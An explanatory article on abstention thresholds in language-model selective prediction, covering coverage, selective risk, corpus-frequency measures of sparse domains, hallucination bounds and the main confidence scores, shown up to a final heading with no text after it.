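# Abstention thresholds in selective prediction, and whether they flag domains with little training data

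## What a system decides when it abstains, and what it would mean to flag a sparse domain

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model may decline to answer. An ordinary image classifier labels every picture, even when it has little basis for the label. A selective predictor abstains on some inputs, either by returning "don't know" or by passing the case to a person. C. K. Chow studied this "reject option" in the 1950s. Engineers now apply it to the large language models behind chatbots, which can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

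A language model learns from far more text on some subjects and in some languages than others. If a system abstained mainly where that text was scarce, its abstentions would also reveal gaps in its training data. But a rule can be good at withholding wrong answers without revealing those gaps.

### The answer and the rule that withholds it

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) describes a selective model as a pair of functions (f, g). The prediction function f takes an input x and produces an answer. The selection function g takes the same input and returns 1 if the system should output f(x), or 0 if it should return "don't know". Different developers can build the two functions, so a company can rent f from a supplier and build only g. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) applies this scheme to language models, with the answering model as f and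 the decision to abstain as g.

Usually g depends on a single number, such as a confidence score, which is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. The system abstains when this score is below a threshold, τ. In the notation of Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, g(x) = 1 when the score of x is at least τ, and 0 otherwise. Some papers instead use an uncertainty score, which is meant to be lower when the answer is more likely to be correct, so g(x) = 1 when the score is at most τ. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses an uncertainty score and treats the choice of τ as the central problem.

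Two quantities describe what a threshold achieves. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the questions that it answers. If a system gives R right answers and W wrong ones to N questions, then

coverage = (R + W) / N

selective risk = W / (R + W)

Over a population of inputs, coverage is the average of g(x), and selective risk is the average of loss × g(x), divided by coverage, where the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a system that always abstains has zero coverage, so its selective risk is undefined because the formula divides by zero. A low selective risk therefore means very little unless coverage is reported with it.

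A system might give ten answers with confidences 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, and get the third, eighth, ninth and tenth wrong.

| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 3 | 1 | 30% | 33% |
| 0.96 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% |

A threshold of 0.75 removes three of the four errors but also one correct answer, the seventh. Raising it to 0.95 makes things worse, because it removes more of the correct answers and keeps the remaining error, the third answer, which has a high score. Fisch and colleagues warn that typical selective models may have both faults, accepting wrong predictions made with high confidence and rejecting correct ones made with low confidence.

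The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold τ changes. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) computes both quantities at each value of τ from 0 to 1, then summarises the curve by the area under it (lower is better) and by the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. For the ten answers, risk falls from 40% at full coverage to 14% at 70% coverage, rises to 33% at 30%, and drops to zero at 20%. The curve is usually smoother with thousands of questions, but risk need not fall steadily as coverage decreases.

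Another common summary is the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If correct answers are the positive cases, the example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 20 of them, and the other four all involve the third answer, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83.

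AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how many answers are wrong, so it doesn't show how much the system can answer at a tolerable risk. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that more useful figure. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen-7B could answer only 0.9% of questions at a 10% error rate when the score was the average likelihood of the answer's words, but 46% when the score came from the model's own check of its answer. On TruthfulQA, the same change did much less, lowering error at 80% coverage from 44% to 40%.

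The threshold also only requires a score that orders inputs well. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove this in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* for three versions of the problem, in which the builder fixes a penalty for abstaining (Chow's version), a maximum risk, or a minimum coverage. All three lead to the same kind of rule, which can be built from a score that ranks inputs by their expected loss. If all ten confidences and the threshold were halved, the system would still give the same answers. A score can therefore be useful without being calibrated. Calibration is agreement between confidence and how often the answers are correct, and the ten answers lack it because their confidences average 0.77 while only 60% are right.

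### What makes a domain sparse

None of this refers to the model's training data. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically of more than two billion pages. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

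The web is very uneven. When Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, sorted the text of almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots, about 40% of the documents passed their test for English, in a world with over 7,000 languages. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, give shares of a recent crawl that run from 41% for English down to 0.0001% for Fijian and for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. In a crawl of two billion pages, 0.0001% is about 2,000 pages. (Crawl shares are only a proxy. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates that several models' pretraining data is much more English than Common Crawl is.)

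Language is only one way to divide a corpus. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, use "domain" for any partition of the pretraining data, and sort web pages into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats, such as tutorials or academic writing. A sparse domain is therefore a subject, language or kind of text that has little pretraining data, though not necessarily none. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, find no agreed definition of rare knowledge. They distinguish linguistic, cultural, specialised and temporal rarity, which often overlap. For example, a question about a local statute may be rare in several of these ways. Their temporal category also includes events after the model's training data ends, for which the model has no data rather than little.

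Anyone who wants to detect domains with little training data must first decide how little counts, and there is no natural cut-off for that either. Burkert and colleagues also count institutional and digital support, so they put Kyrgyz in their lowest resource tier and Khmer in the middle one, even though Kyrgyz has the larger share of the crawl.

### Error, unfamiliarity and rarity

The builder of a system may want to know whether the answer to a question is likely to be wrong, whether the input is unlike some reference set of data, or whether the question's domain was rare in pretraining. Confidence scores are meant to predict errors, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are meant to measure how unlike a reference set an input or output is. Neither is meant to measure how rare a domain was in pretraining.

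Suppose a bank in Malta runs an assistant for its customers, and the reference set is last year's emails, in English and Maltese. The judgements in this table are illustrative.

| Message | Answer likely wrong? | Unlike the reference emails? | Domain rare in pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese email asking for opening hours, which the assistant has on file | no | no | yes |
| English email asking whether a certain share will rise tomorrow | yes | no | no |
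| English football report, with a request to shorten it | no | yes | no |
| Email in Tigrinya about an obscure inheritance rule | yes | yes | yes |

Cases like the Tigrinya email make the three properties easy to treat as one, and researchers who study OOD detection commonly do so. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) observes that most studies in this area define a classifier and state that the purpose is to catch its errors, but then test whether the method detects a shift in the data.

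*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured how far error and unfamiliarity diverge in image classifiers. In one test, the brightness of test pictures was gradually increased. Once the pictures differed visibly from the training set, accuracy had dropped from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected all of them would have rejected four correct labels for every wrong one. The paper then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which flags every foreign image and no familiar one, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. In 18 set-ups, the foreign images belonged to classes that the classifier did not have, so every label it gave them was wrong and the detector caught all of those errors. The median share of all errors caught was still below 93%, because the detector missed every mistake on ordinary test images.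 These are small classifiers from an earlier period, but their size does not explain the gap, since the simulated detector was already perfect.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) gives the theoretical reason. The best rule for rejecting errors depends on the probability of the most likely label, while the best rule for rejecting foreign inputs depends on how much more probable the input is under the familiar data than under the foreign data. Tuning a model to reject foreign inputs often makes it worse at rejecting errors. A detector built on a classifier's features can also miss foreign inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector that measured distance in the classifier's internal features separated the dogs from the familiar classes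 with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the classifier's training had not required the features that tell a dog from a cat.

Unfamiliarity can also differ from rarity for the simpler reason that someone chooses the reference set. If that set includes Maltese emails, a Maltese email looks ordinary, whatever the model saw in pretraining. Using the whole pretraining corpus as the reference wouldn't help much, because it contains the sparse domain too, though only in small amounts. Li and colleagues note that an unusual input may come from a low-density region of the training distribution without any distribution shift. On a strict reading of "out of distribution", then, a good detector should let a sparse domain through.

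Models make more errors, on average, on material that is rare in their training data. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and found a correlation of 0.86 between translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of the crawl. That correlation is strong, but it compares whole languages rather than single questions. Rarity makes a wrong answer more likely but doesn't determine whether a particular answer is wrong, and many wrong answers come from domains with abundant text.

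### Judging abstention as a detector

How well abstentions signal sparse domains has to be measured separately. Flag recall is the share of sparse-domain questions on which the system abstains or raises a flag. Flag precision is the share of abstentions and flags that occur on sparse-domain questions.

In the ten-answer example, a threshold of 0.75 makes the system abstain on the last four answers. It works well as an error filter, because it catches three of the four errors and only one of its four abstentions is on a correct answer. If the third, fifth and ninth questions came from a sparse domain, the system would abstain on only one of them, the ninth. Flag recall would be one in three, and flag precision would be 25%, which is worse than the 30% precision that random abstention would give on average. If the sparse questions were instead the eighth, ninth and tenth, flag recall would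 be 100% and flag precision 75%. Coverage, selective risk and the entire risk-coverage curve are the same in both cases.

The same is true across all thresholds, as measured by AUROC. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.83. For using low confidence to identify sparse questions, it is 0.52 in the unlucky arrangement and 1.0 in the lucky one. A good error-detection score therefore doesn't show whether abstention flags sparse domains, which can only be measured by labeling the questions by domain and recalculating.

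It is hard to predict which arrangement is closer to the truth. According to Badhe and colleagues, models often give fluent false answers on rare topics where they might have expressed doubt, but later training can also teach them to hedge or abstain on obscure questions.

Flag recall and flag precision can each mislead when read alone. A system that abstains on everything has perfect flag recall, so recall should be read alongside coverage. Flag precision depends heavily on how common sparse questions are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions come from sparse domains, and a system abstains on half of those and a tenth of the others. Sorting the questions by domain would reveal the fivefold difference in abstention rates. But the abstentions would include 50 sparse questions and 990 common ones, so flag precision would be under 5%.

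## Finding out which domains are sparse in the pretraining data

To compute flag recall and flag precision, a tester needs a list of the questions that come from sparse domains, and that list must be independent of the model's behaviour. If a tester called a domain sparse because the model does badly there, abstention would track sparsity almost by construction. The natural independent source is the pretraining corpus. Some developers publish theirs, so anyone with enough computing power can measure how much of it covers a domain, though it is less obvious what to count.

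### Counting documents

One measure of how well pretraining data covers a factual question is the number of documents that mention both the thing asked about and the answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted these documents in five corpora of mostly English text. They ran an entity linker, which matches names in text to entries in a knowledge base, over 2.1 terabytes of data. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

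When the team read one such document, chosen at random, for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained the answer, 27% contained other useful information, and 40% were irrelevant. That much noise is tolerable in an average over thousands of questions, but much less so in a label for a single question.

The method also fails for the sparsest cases, which matter most here. The team discarded a question if it found no document mentioning both entities, reasoning that the linker had probably made a mistake. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) counts how often two entities occur together in a snapshot of Wikipedia, and records a failed lookup separately from a successful search with zero matches. A test of sparse domains needs that distinction because a true zero is the clearest case of sparsity.

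Counting the documents that mention the question's entity, or those that mention the answer, takes less computation than counting the documents that mention both. Each of these single counts rises with accuracy overall, but Kandpal and colleagues found that the relationship disappears among pairs that occur together in fewer than five documents. Florence, for example, appears in a huge number of documents, but few of them concern any particular minor poet born there. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern inside OLMo, a family of open models. How well a simple linear map captured a relation, such as company and chief executive, correlated at 0.82 with the frequency of the subject-object pair, 0.66 with the frequency of the subject alone, and 0.59 with the frequency of the object alone.

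Using a narrower window of text removes some chance co-occurrences. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact only when both entities occur in the same sentence. This method has to recognise "Boeing" and "Boeing Commercial Airplanes" as the same company, and it misses facts spread over two sentences. *LMEnt* (2025) also resolves indirect mentions, such as pronouns, in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. Most of its 7.3 million entities still appear rarely. About 13,000 have more than 1,000 hyperlinks, while about a million have exactly one.

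### Counting strings

If a question is about a phrase rather than a named entity, such as who said "I think, therefore I am", a tester can count how often the wording appears in a corpus. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) does this with a suffix array over the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama, an open corpus modelled on the original LLaMA's training data.

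A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted (in effect) alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all the places where a given phrase begins are next to one another. A search that halves the list at each step finds the first and last of these places, and the distance between them gives the count. With 1.3 trillion positions, each search takes about 40 steps.

Infini-gram, a public index, is fast but matches only exact strings. *Counting Clues* (2025), which uses it to count mentions of medical diagnoses, had to add up the counts for variants with and without capital letters and a leading space. Infini-gram can also count two terms together, but only within a window of 1,000 tokens, and it returns an estimate when either term occurs more than 500,000 times.

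Paraphrase is a bigger problem. Text on the same subject may be worded differently, so a zero count for a long string is weak evidence that its subject is sparse. Zhang and colleagues found that 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences in NQ-Open, a set of ordinary factual questions, occur nowhere in RedPajama. One of the missing sequences in their question sets is "asked king to send him", which is not specialised language.

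Entity linking handles paraphrase better, but both methods miss translations unless the count covers every language. A model might answer a question in Maltese about a Maltese bishop using what it learned from an English encyclopedia article, so a count of Maltese documents would understate the relevant text in its training data. Kandpal and colleagues counted only the English part of the multilingual corpus used to train the BLOOM models, and left open whether those models transfer facts between languages.

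Text from related domains can help in the same way. A model trained on little text about Faroese grammar may have seen a good deal about Icelandic. For some facts, the number of documents that state them hardly matters. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) uses a distinction between arbitrary facts, such as a novel's year of publication, and systematic facts, which follow from a rule. For example, a model can learn that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without seeing any document that contains the comparison.

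### Proxies for a secret corpus

When a developer keeps the corpus secret, testers have to use a proxy. Mallen and colleagues used an entity's popularity on Wikipedia, which is easy to measure by counting page views or links to the entity's page. For GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues took counts from a public corpus of web pages and scaled them up to the presumed size of OpenAI's corpus.

A tester can probably separate the rarer questions from the more common ones using a corpus other than the model's own. Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rank correlations between corpora ran from 0.87 to 0.97, with Wikipedia at the lower end. Using another corpus to conclude that a secret one had fewer than ten documents on a given question would be much riskier. The correlations also come from English text and from questions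 mostly about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so they may not hold for small languages or the rarest facts.

Popularity is also measured for an entity rather than for each fact about it, so Einstein's page counts as popular even when the question is about his landlord. And no proxy from outside the training data can show which parts of the web a developer filtered out or repeated.

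### How accuracy falls with the count

Kandpal and colleagues tested models that were large for their time and had public training data. BLOOM-176B correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had ten relevant documents in its training data, and over 55% of those that had ten thousand.

A 30-point difference in accuracy is large, but abstention would still be a mediocre flag for sparsity. If half the questions in a test had ten relevant pretraining documents each and half had ten thousand, and BLOOM-176B abstained on exactly the questions it would get wrong, it would abstain on 75% of the rare questions and about 45% of the common ones. As a flag for rare questions, abstention would have 75% recall and a little over 60% precision, compared with 50% precision for random abstention.

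The correlation might have arisen because rare questions are harder in some other way. Kandpal and colleagues checked this against human annotators, who did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators had the source text in front of them, so their success shows only that the rare questions were clear and answerable. The questions might still have been hard to answer from memory.

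Retraining gives better evidence. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, an English web corpus. They grouped questions into tenfold bands by number of relevant documents, sampled 100 questions from each band, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The difference was small on questions that had few, since the first model had already done badly on them. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. That probably explains some of the drop, but it would not explain why the drop was so much larger for questions with many relevant documents.

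GPT-Neo models given a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer improved most on rare questions, reversing the earlier trend so that they did better on rare questions than on common ones. A keyword search that added three Wikipedia paragraphs to each prompt also improved accuracy at every document count, especially on rare questions, although the search was slightly worse at finding rare material. With good retrieval, then, a domain can be sparse in the pretraining data without producing many errors, and a confidence threshold should trigger less often there.

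Extrapolating from the BLOOM models, the team estimated that a model without retrieval would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy on rare questions. That estimate assumed larger models of the same kind, and later work gives a more complicated account.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and a program checked every reference against bibliographic databases. The topics ranged from ones with millions of published works to ones with fewer than 50. For 16 models from four families, they fitted

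quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic in the OpenAlex catalogue (a proxy for training data), and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. These two variables explain 60% of the variation in quality. In a straight-line version of the fit, ten times as many works on a topic adds about 0.08 to the score, while ten times as many parameters adds about 0.22 within the Llama family.

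Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy is ambiguous, because a topic with more works probably has more training text but also more distinct facts to learn. Each model could also choose its references, so it could give the famous ones on a broad topic. Still, the association between topic frequency and quality held across all 38 models, including closed ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact also strongly predicts recall across languages in OLMo, from early in training.

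In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to study whether rare facts are missing from a model or stored but hard to recall. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears and asked for the answer or the continuation. To test recall, they asked four differently worded questions without the passage, two of them with subject and object reversed, and required the model to succeed on all four.

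By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking (reasoning before answering). Storage rates for popular and long-tail facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. Across the models tested, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

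So much newer models still have more trouble with rare facts, but at least for facts on Wikipedia, this is now mostly because they fail to recall what they have learned. Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, and a model might well never have learned a fact from an undigitised parish register. The result also makes abstentions harder to interpret. If GPT-5 declines to answer a question about an obscure footballer, it may have learned the fact but be unable to recall it when the question is worded that way.

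### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum error rate, which none of the above provides, from facts that a corpus mentions exactly once. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends it to cover questions and abstentions. The extended result appeared in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). "Hallucination" here means a plausible false statement.

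The derivation uses Alan Turing's estimate of the missing mass, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The missing mass is the probability that the next item drawn from a source has not yet appeared in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once (singletons).

Suppose a small corpus mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two private citizens once each. Two of the ten mentions are singletons, so the estimated chance that the next mention concerns somebody new is 20%. This works because a mention removed at random would be new to the other nine exactly when it was a singleton. A guarantee in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* implies that with a million mentions, the estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the truth with 99%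 probability.

For a person whose birthday never appears in the corpus, nothing in training separates the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Suppose one used the model to judge whether proposed birthdays are valid, with half of the proposals true and half false. On unseen people it could do no better than chance, so its rate of misjudgement over all proposals would be at least about half the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues prove separately that a model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges them in such a test. The factors of one half and two cancel, which leaves the missing mass, and the singleton rate estimates that. In full, with probability of at least 99%,

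error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. Specifically, δ compares the probability that the model and the training distribution give to the answers that the model rates above 1/E.

Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a base model, which has had no training after pretraining, should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. (Strictly, the theorem uses the share of mentions, which can differ from the share of people. In the tiny corpus, half of the four people are singletons but the rate is 20%.) With s = 0.2, E = 364 and 100 million training examples, the theorem subtracts 0.005 for the number of wrong dates and 0.015 for sample size, so a perfectly calibrated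 model errs at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples, the sample-size correction grows to 0.118 and the minimum error rate falls to about 8%. The theorem also gives an upper bound, which shows that the lower bound is close to the best possible. With 100 million examples, some calibrated model would err on no more than about 20.1%.

The formula relies on the strong assumptions that each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, that there is only one way to write that answer, and that the training data contain no errors. It also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them. Genealogists often ask about people the corpus rarely mentions, so an assistant for them could have a far higher error rate than the formula implies.

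Most importantly, the model has to be calibrated, meaning that δ is small. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, but a model that replied "I don't know" about every unseen person would make no errors and have a large δ. Later training can move a model towards abstaining in this way, though Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining discourage it.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between singletons (facts that occur only once in the training data) and hallucination in very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 film facts at a time and varied the share of singletons. As that share went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed well below the singleton share because miscalibration, which the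 bound subtracts, also rose. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40%, which fits the theory, but it also made the model overconfident about those examples.

The bound explains only some errors. Corpora mention most country capitals many times, so the singleton rate is zero and the bound gives no information. Books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, on publishers' sites and in reference lists, yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. The *Nature* paper attributes these to models that represent the data poorly. Models can also sometimes infer true statements they haven't seen. Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model could almost never produce a true statement absent from its training data. In their own experiments on materials and gene regulation, where unseen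 facts follow partly from known ones, training sets with more singletons led to more correct discoveries.

The singleton rate of each domain could serve as a measure of sparsity, but it wouldn't measure how much text the domain has. Obituaries could fill millions of pages and still have a very high singleton rate, because each one records a death that no other page mentions. A small language would have a low singleton rate if its few websites all repeated the same facts.

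### Corpus counts as a warning for single answers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether counts can show that a particular answer is wrong. They had two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, answer questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and CoQA. In CoQA, the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer. They looked up the counts for sequences of one to five tokens from each question, sequences of one or two tokens from each answer, and the whole answer as a string. An answer counted as hallucinated if it did not exactly match a reference answer. A looser criterion, based on overlap in wording, gave broadly similar trends.

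For the 7-billion-parameter model, the frequency of the question's wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. On CoQA it did not measurably help, presumably because the model could read the answer in the passage. The average log-probability of the generated tokens, an ordinary confidence score, did better than any frequency count on all three datasets.

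The weakness may come partly from averaging raw counts, because the average mostly reflects the most common strings in a question, while the rare ones are more likely to show what is unusual about it. For example, a question about who wrote the Communist Manifesto, published on 21 February 1848, contains the strings "Manifesto", which occurs about 1.6 million times in the indexed corpus, and "21, 1848", which occurs about 4,600 times.

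The team also trained small decision trees to predict hallucination. The samples had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives accuracy for trees with at most three successive splits and for a single threshold on log-probability. The ranges are standard deviations over five runs.

| Question set | Threshold on log-probability | Tree, log-probability only | Tree, with raw counts added |
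|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 ± 0.018 | 0.773 ± 0.026 | 0.781 ± 0.026 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 ± 0.126 | 0.588 ± 0.076 | 0.727 ± 0.057 |
| CoQA | 0.697 ± 0.012 | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 |

The gain on TriviaQA is well within the noise. On NQ-Open, accuracy rises from 0.59 to 0.73, but the tree without counts did worse than the plain threshold, and the ranges for the threshold and the tree with counts overlap. The difference is clearer under the looser criterion, where the threshold scores 0.51 and the tree with counts scores 0.61. But the counts may not explain the whole gain, because the tree with counts also used the log-probability of the question. When the team replaced raw counts with a score for how predictable each token is from the ones before it, accuracy on NQ-Open was only 0.55.

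Generated answers that were more common in the corpus were more often right, but only up to a certain frequency. Very frequent answers were often wrong, because many of them were templates or fragments of formatting. The prompts listed example questions and answers marked "Q:" and "A:", and the model sometimes replied with just "Q:", as though starting another question. That string is very common on the web, and the model could produce it with fairly high probability, so a confidence threshold might fail to reject it.

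Zhang and colleagues examined a tree built on the predictability scores for NQ-Open. One branch isolated 57 hallucinated answers, and every example answer they print from it is "Q:". The questions were about the completion of the Tower of London, the number of episodes in a season of *Nashville*, and the length of a year on Venus. The web covers these subjects well, and the errors came from a formatting fault.

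## Choosing the confidence score

Corpus counts are often unavailable and only weakly indicate whether a single answer is correct, so developers usually take the confidence score from the model itself. The main options differ in the model access and compute they need, and in which errors they miss.

### Scores from a single answer

For a classifier, or a language model that picks from lettered options, the simplest score is the maximum class probability:

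confidence = max p(c | x), taken over all options c

If a model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, it answers A with confidence 0.70. This score requires no extra computation, because the model already computes those probabilities to answer.

Free text has no fixed list of options. But a language model writes one token at a time, and each token has a probability given the question x and the tokens before it. The mean token log-probability of an answer with L tokens is

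confidence = (1/L) × Σ log p(token l | x, earlier tokens)

In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out that perplexity is the average token log-probability on another scale. Dividing by L stops long answers from scoring badly just because they are long, but it also reduces the effect of a single uncertain token on the score. Suppose a model treats the year "1861" as one token and gives it a probability of 0.3. If the model replies with the year alone, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.3. If it replies with a sentence whose five other tokens each have probability 0.99, the mean rises to 0.81, though the model is no surer of the year.

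P(True) avoids this by asking the model about its answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, introduced the method. The model first proposes an answer ŷ. A second prompt shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true or false, and the score is

P(True) = p("True" | x, ŷ, the request to judge)

This takes one short extra call, which only has to produce a single token.

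Stated confidence is a cruder score, a number such as 85 out of 100 that the prompt asks the model to write next to its answer. It works with any chatbot, including those that hide their token probabilities, but the number may be missing or uninformative. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) could extract a rating from GPT-4.1 mini on only 39 of 50 graduate-level science questions and 3 of 50 competition mathematics problems. The mathematics ratings were nearly all around 92%, although the model got most of the problems wrong.

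A probe instead reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one of its layers computes for a token. The usual probe is a logistic regression,

confidence = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, σ squeezes the result between 0 and 1, and the builder fits w and b to questions for which the model's answer is known to be right or wrong. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, fitted each of their probes on 700 such questions. They used the hidden state at the last token before the answer begins, so the system can abstain without writing anything.

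Probes need labelled answers, which are scarcest in domains with little training data. Anthropic's researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, the probability that they could answer a question correctly. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there. The predicted probabilities also rose, as they should, when the prompt contained relevant source material.

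### Scores from several answers

A builder can also run the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see whether the answers agree. If the most common answer appears n times in K samples, then

agreement = n / K

Exact matching works for lettered options and numbers. In free text, "1871" and "He was born in 1871" are the same answer, but exact matching would wrongly count them as disagreeing.

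Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. A second, smaller model checks whether one answer entails another, and two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. In the version that simply counts answers, with nᵢ of the K samples in group i,

semantic entropy = −Σ (nᵢ/K) ln (nᵢ/K)

Suppose a model answers the question "In what year was the Maltese poet Dun Karm born?" ten times. It gives the correct year, 1871, seven times, 1861 twice and 1881 once.

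| Group | Share of samples | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| 1861 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 1881 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.802 |

The entropy is 0.80, on a scale that runs from 0, when all ten answers are the same, to ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ. Agreement is 0.7. If the three minority answers had all been 1861, agreement would still be 0.7 but entropy would fall to 0.61, because the answers would be split between two years instead of three. Other versions of semantic entropy weight each group by the probability of its answers, which requires token probabilities.

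Now suppose all ten samples are 1861. They form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0 and agreement is perfect. Both values would be the same if all ten samples were 1871.

| Score | Access needed | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | option probabilities | none |
| Mean token log-probability | token probabilities | none |
| P(True) | token probabilities | one short call |
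| Stated confidence | text only | a few tokens, or one short call |
| Agreement | text only | up to K more answers |
| Semantic entropy (by counts) | text only | up to K more answers, plus the entailment checks |
| Hidden-state probe | hidden states | almost none, once fitted to labelled answers |

The extra answers needed for semantic entropy are often worth the added computation. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compared several scores on the same three models and three sets of factual questions, withholding the same number of answers with each score. Of the withheld answers, 59% were wrong with mean log-probability and 85% with semantic entropy. Phillips and colleagues found the same order in four other small models. On TriviaQA, for instance, the average AUROC for catching wrong answers was 0.65 for log-probability, 0.80 for the probe and 0.83 for semantic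 entropy.

These rankings don't transfer well to other tasks. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 scores on four tasks, using three older models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. When they kept the model and changed the task, the scores' rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of about 0.1, where 1 means the same order). Changing the model but not the task preserved more of the order, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.71. In one case, where Llama-2-13B had to stick to a supplied text, response length predicted errors better than any of the confidence scores.

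A score can also get worse when developers update the model. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, further training for accuracy made all three models more accurate, but in Llama-3.1-8B it often made log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe refitted to the updated model held up better.

### Errors that repeat

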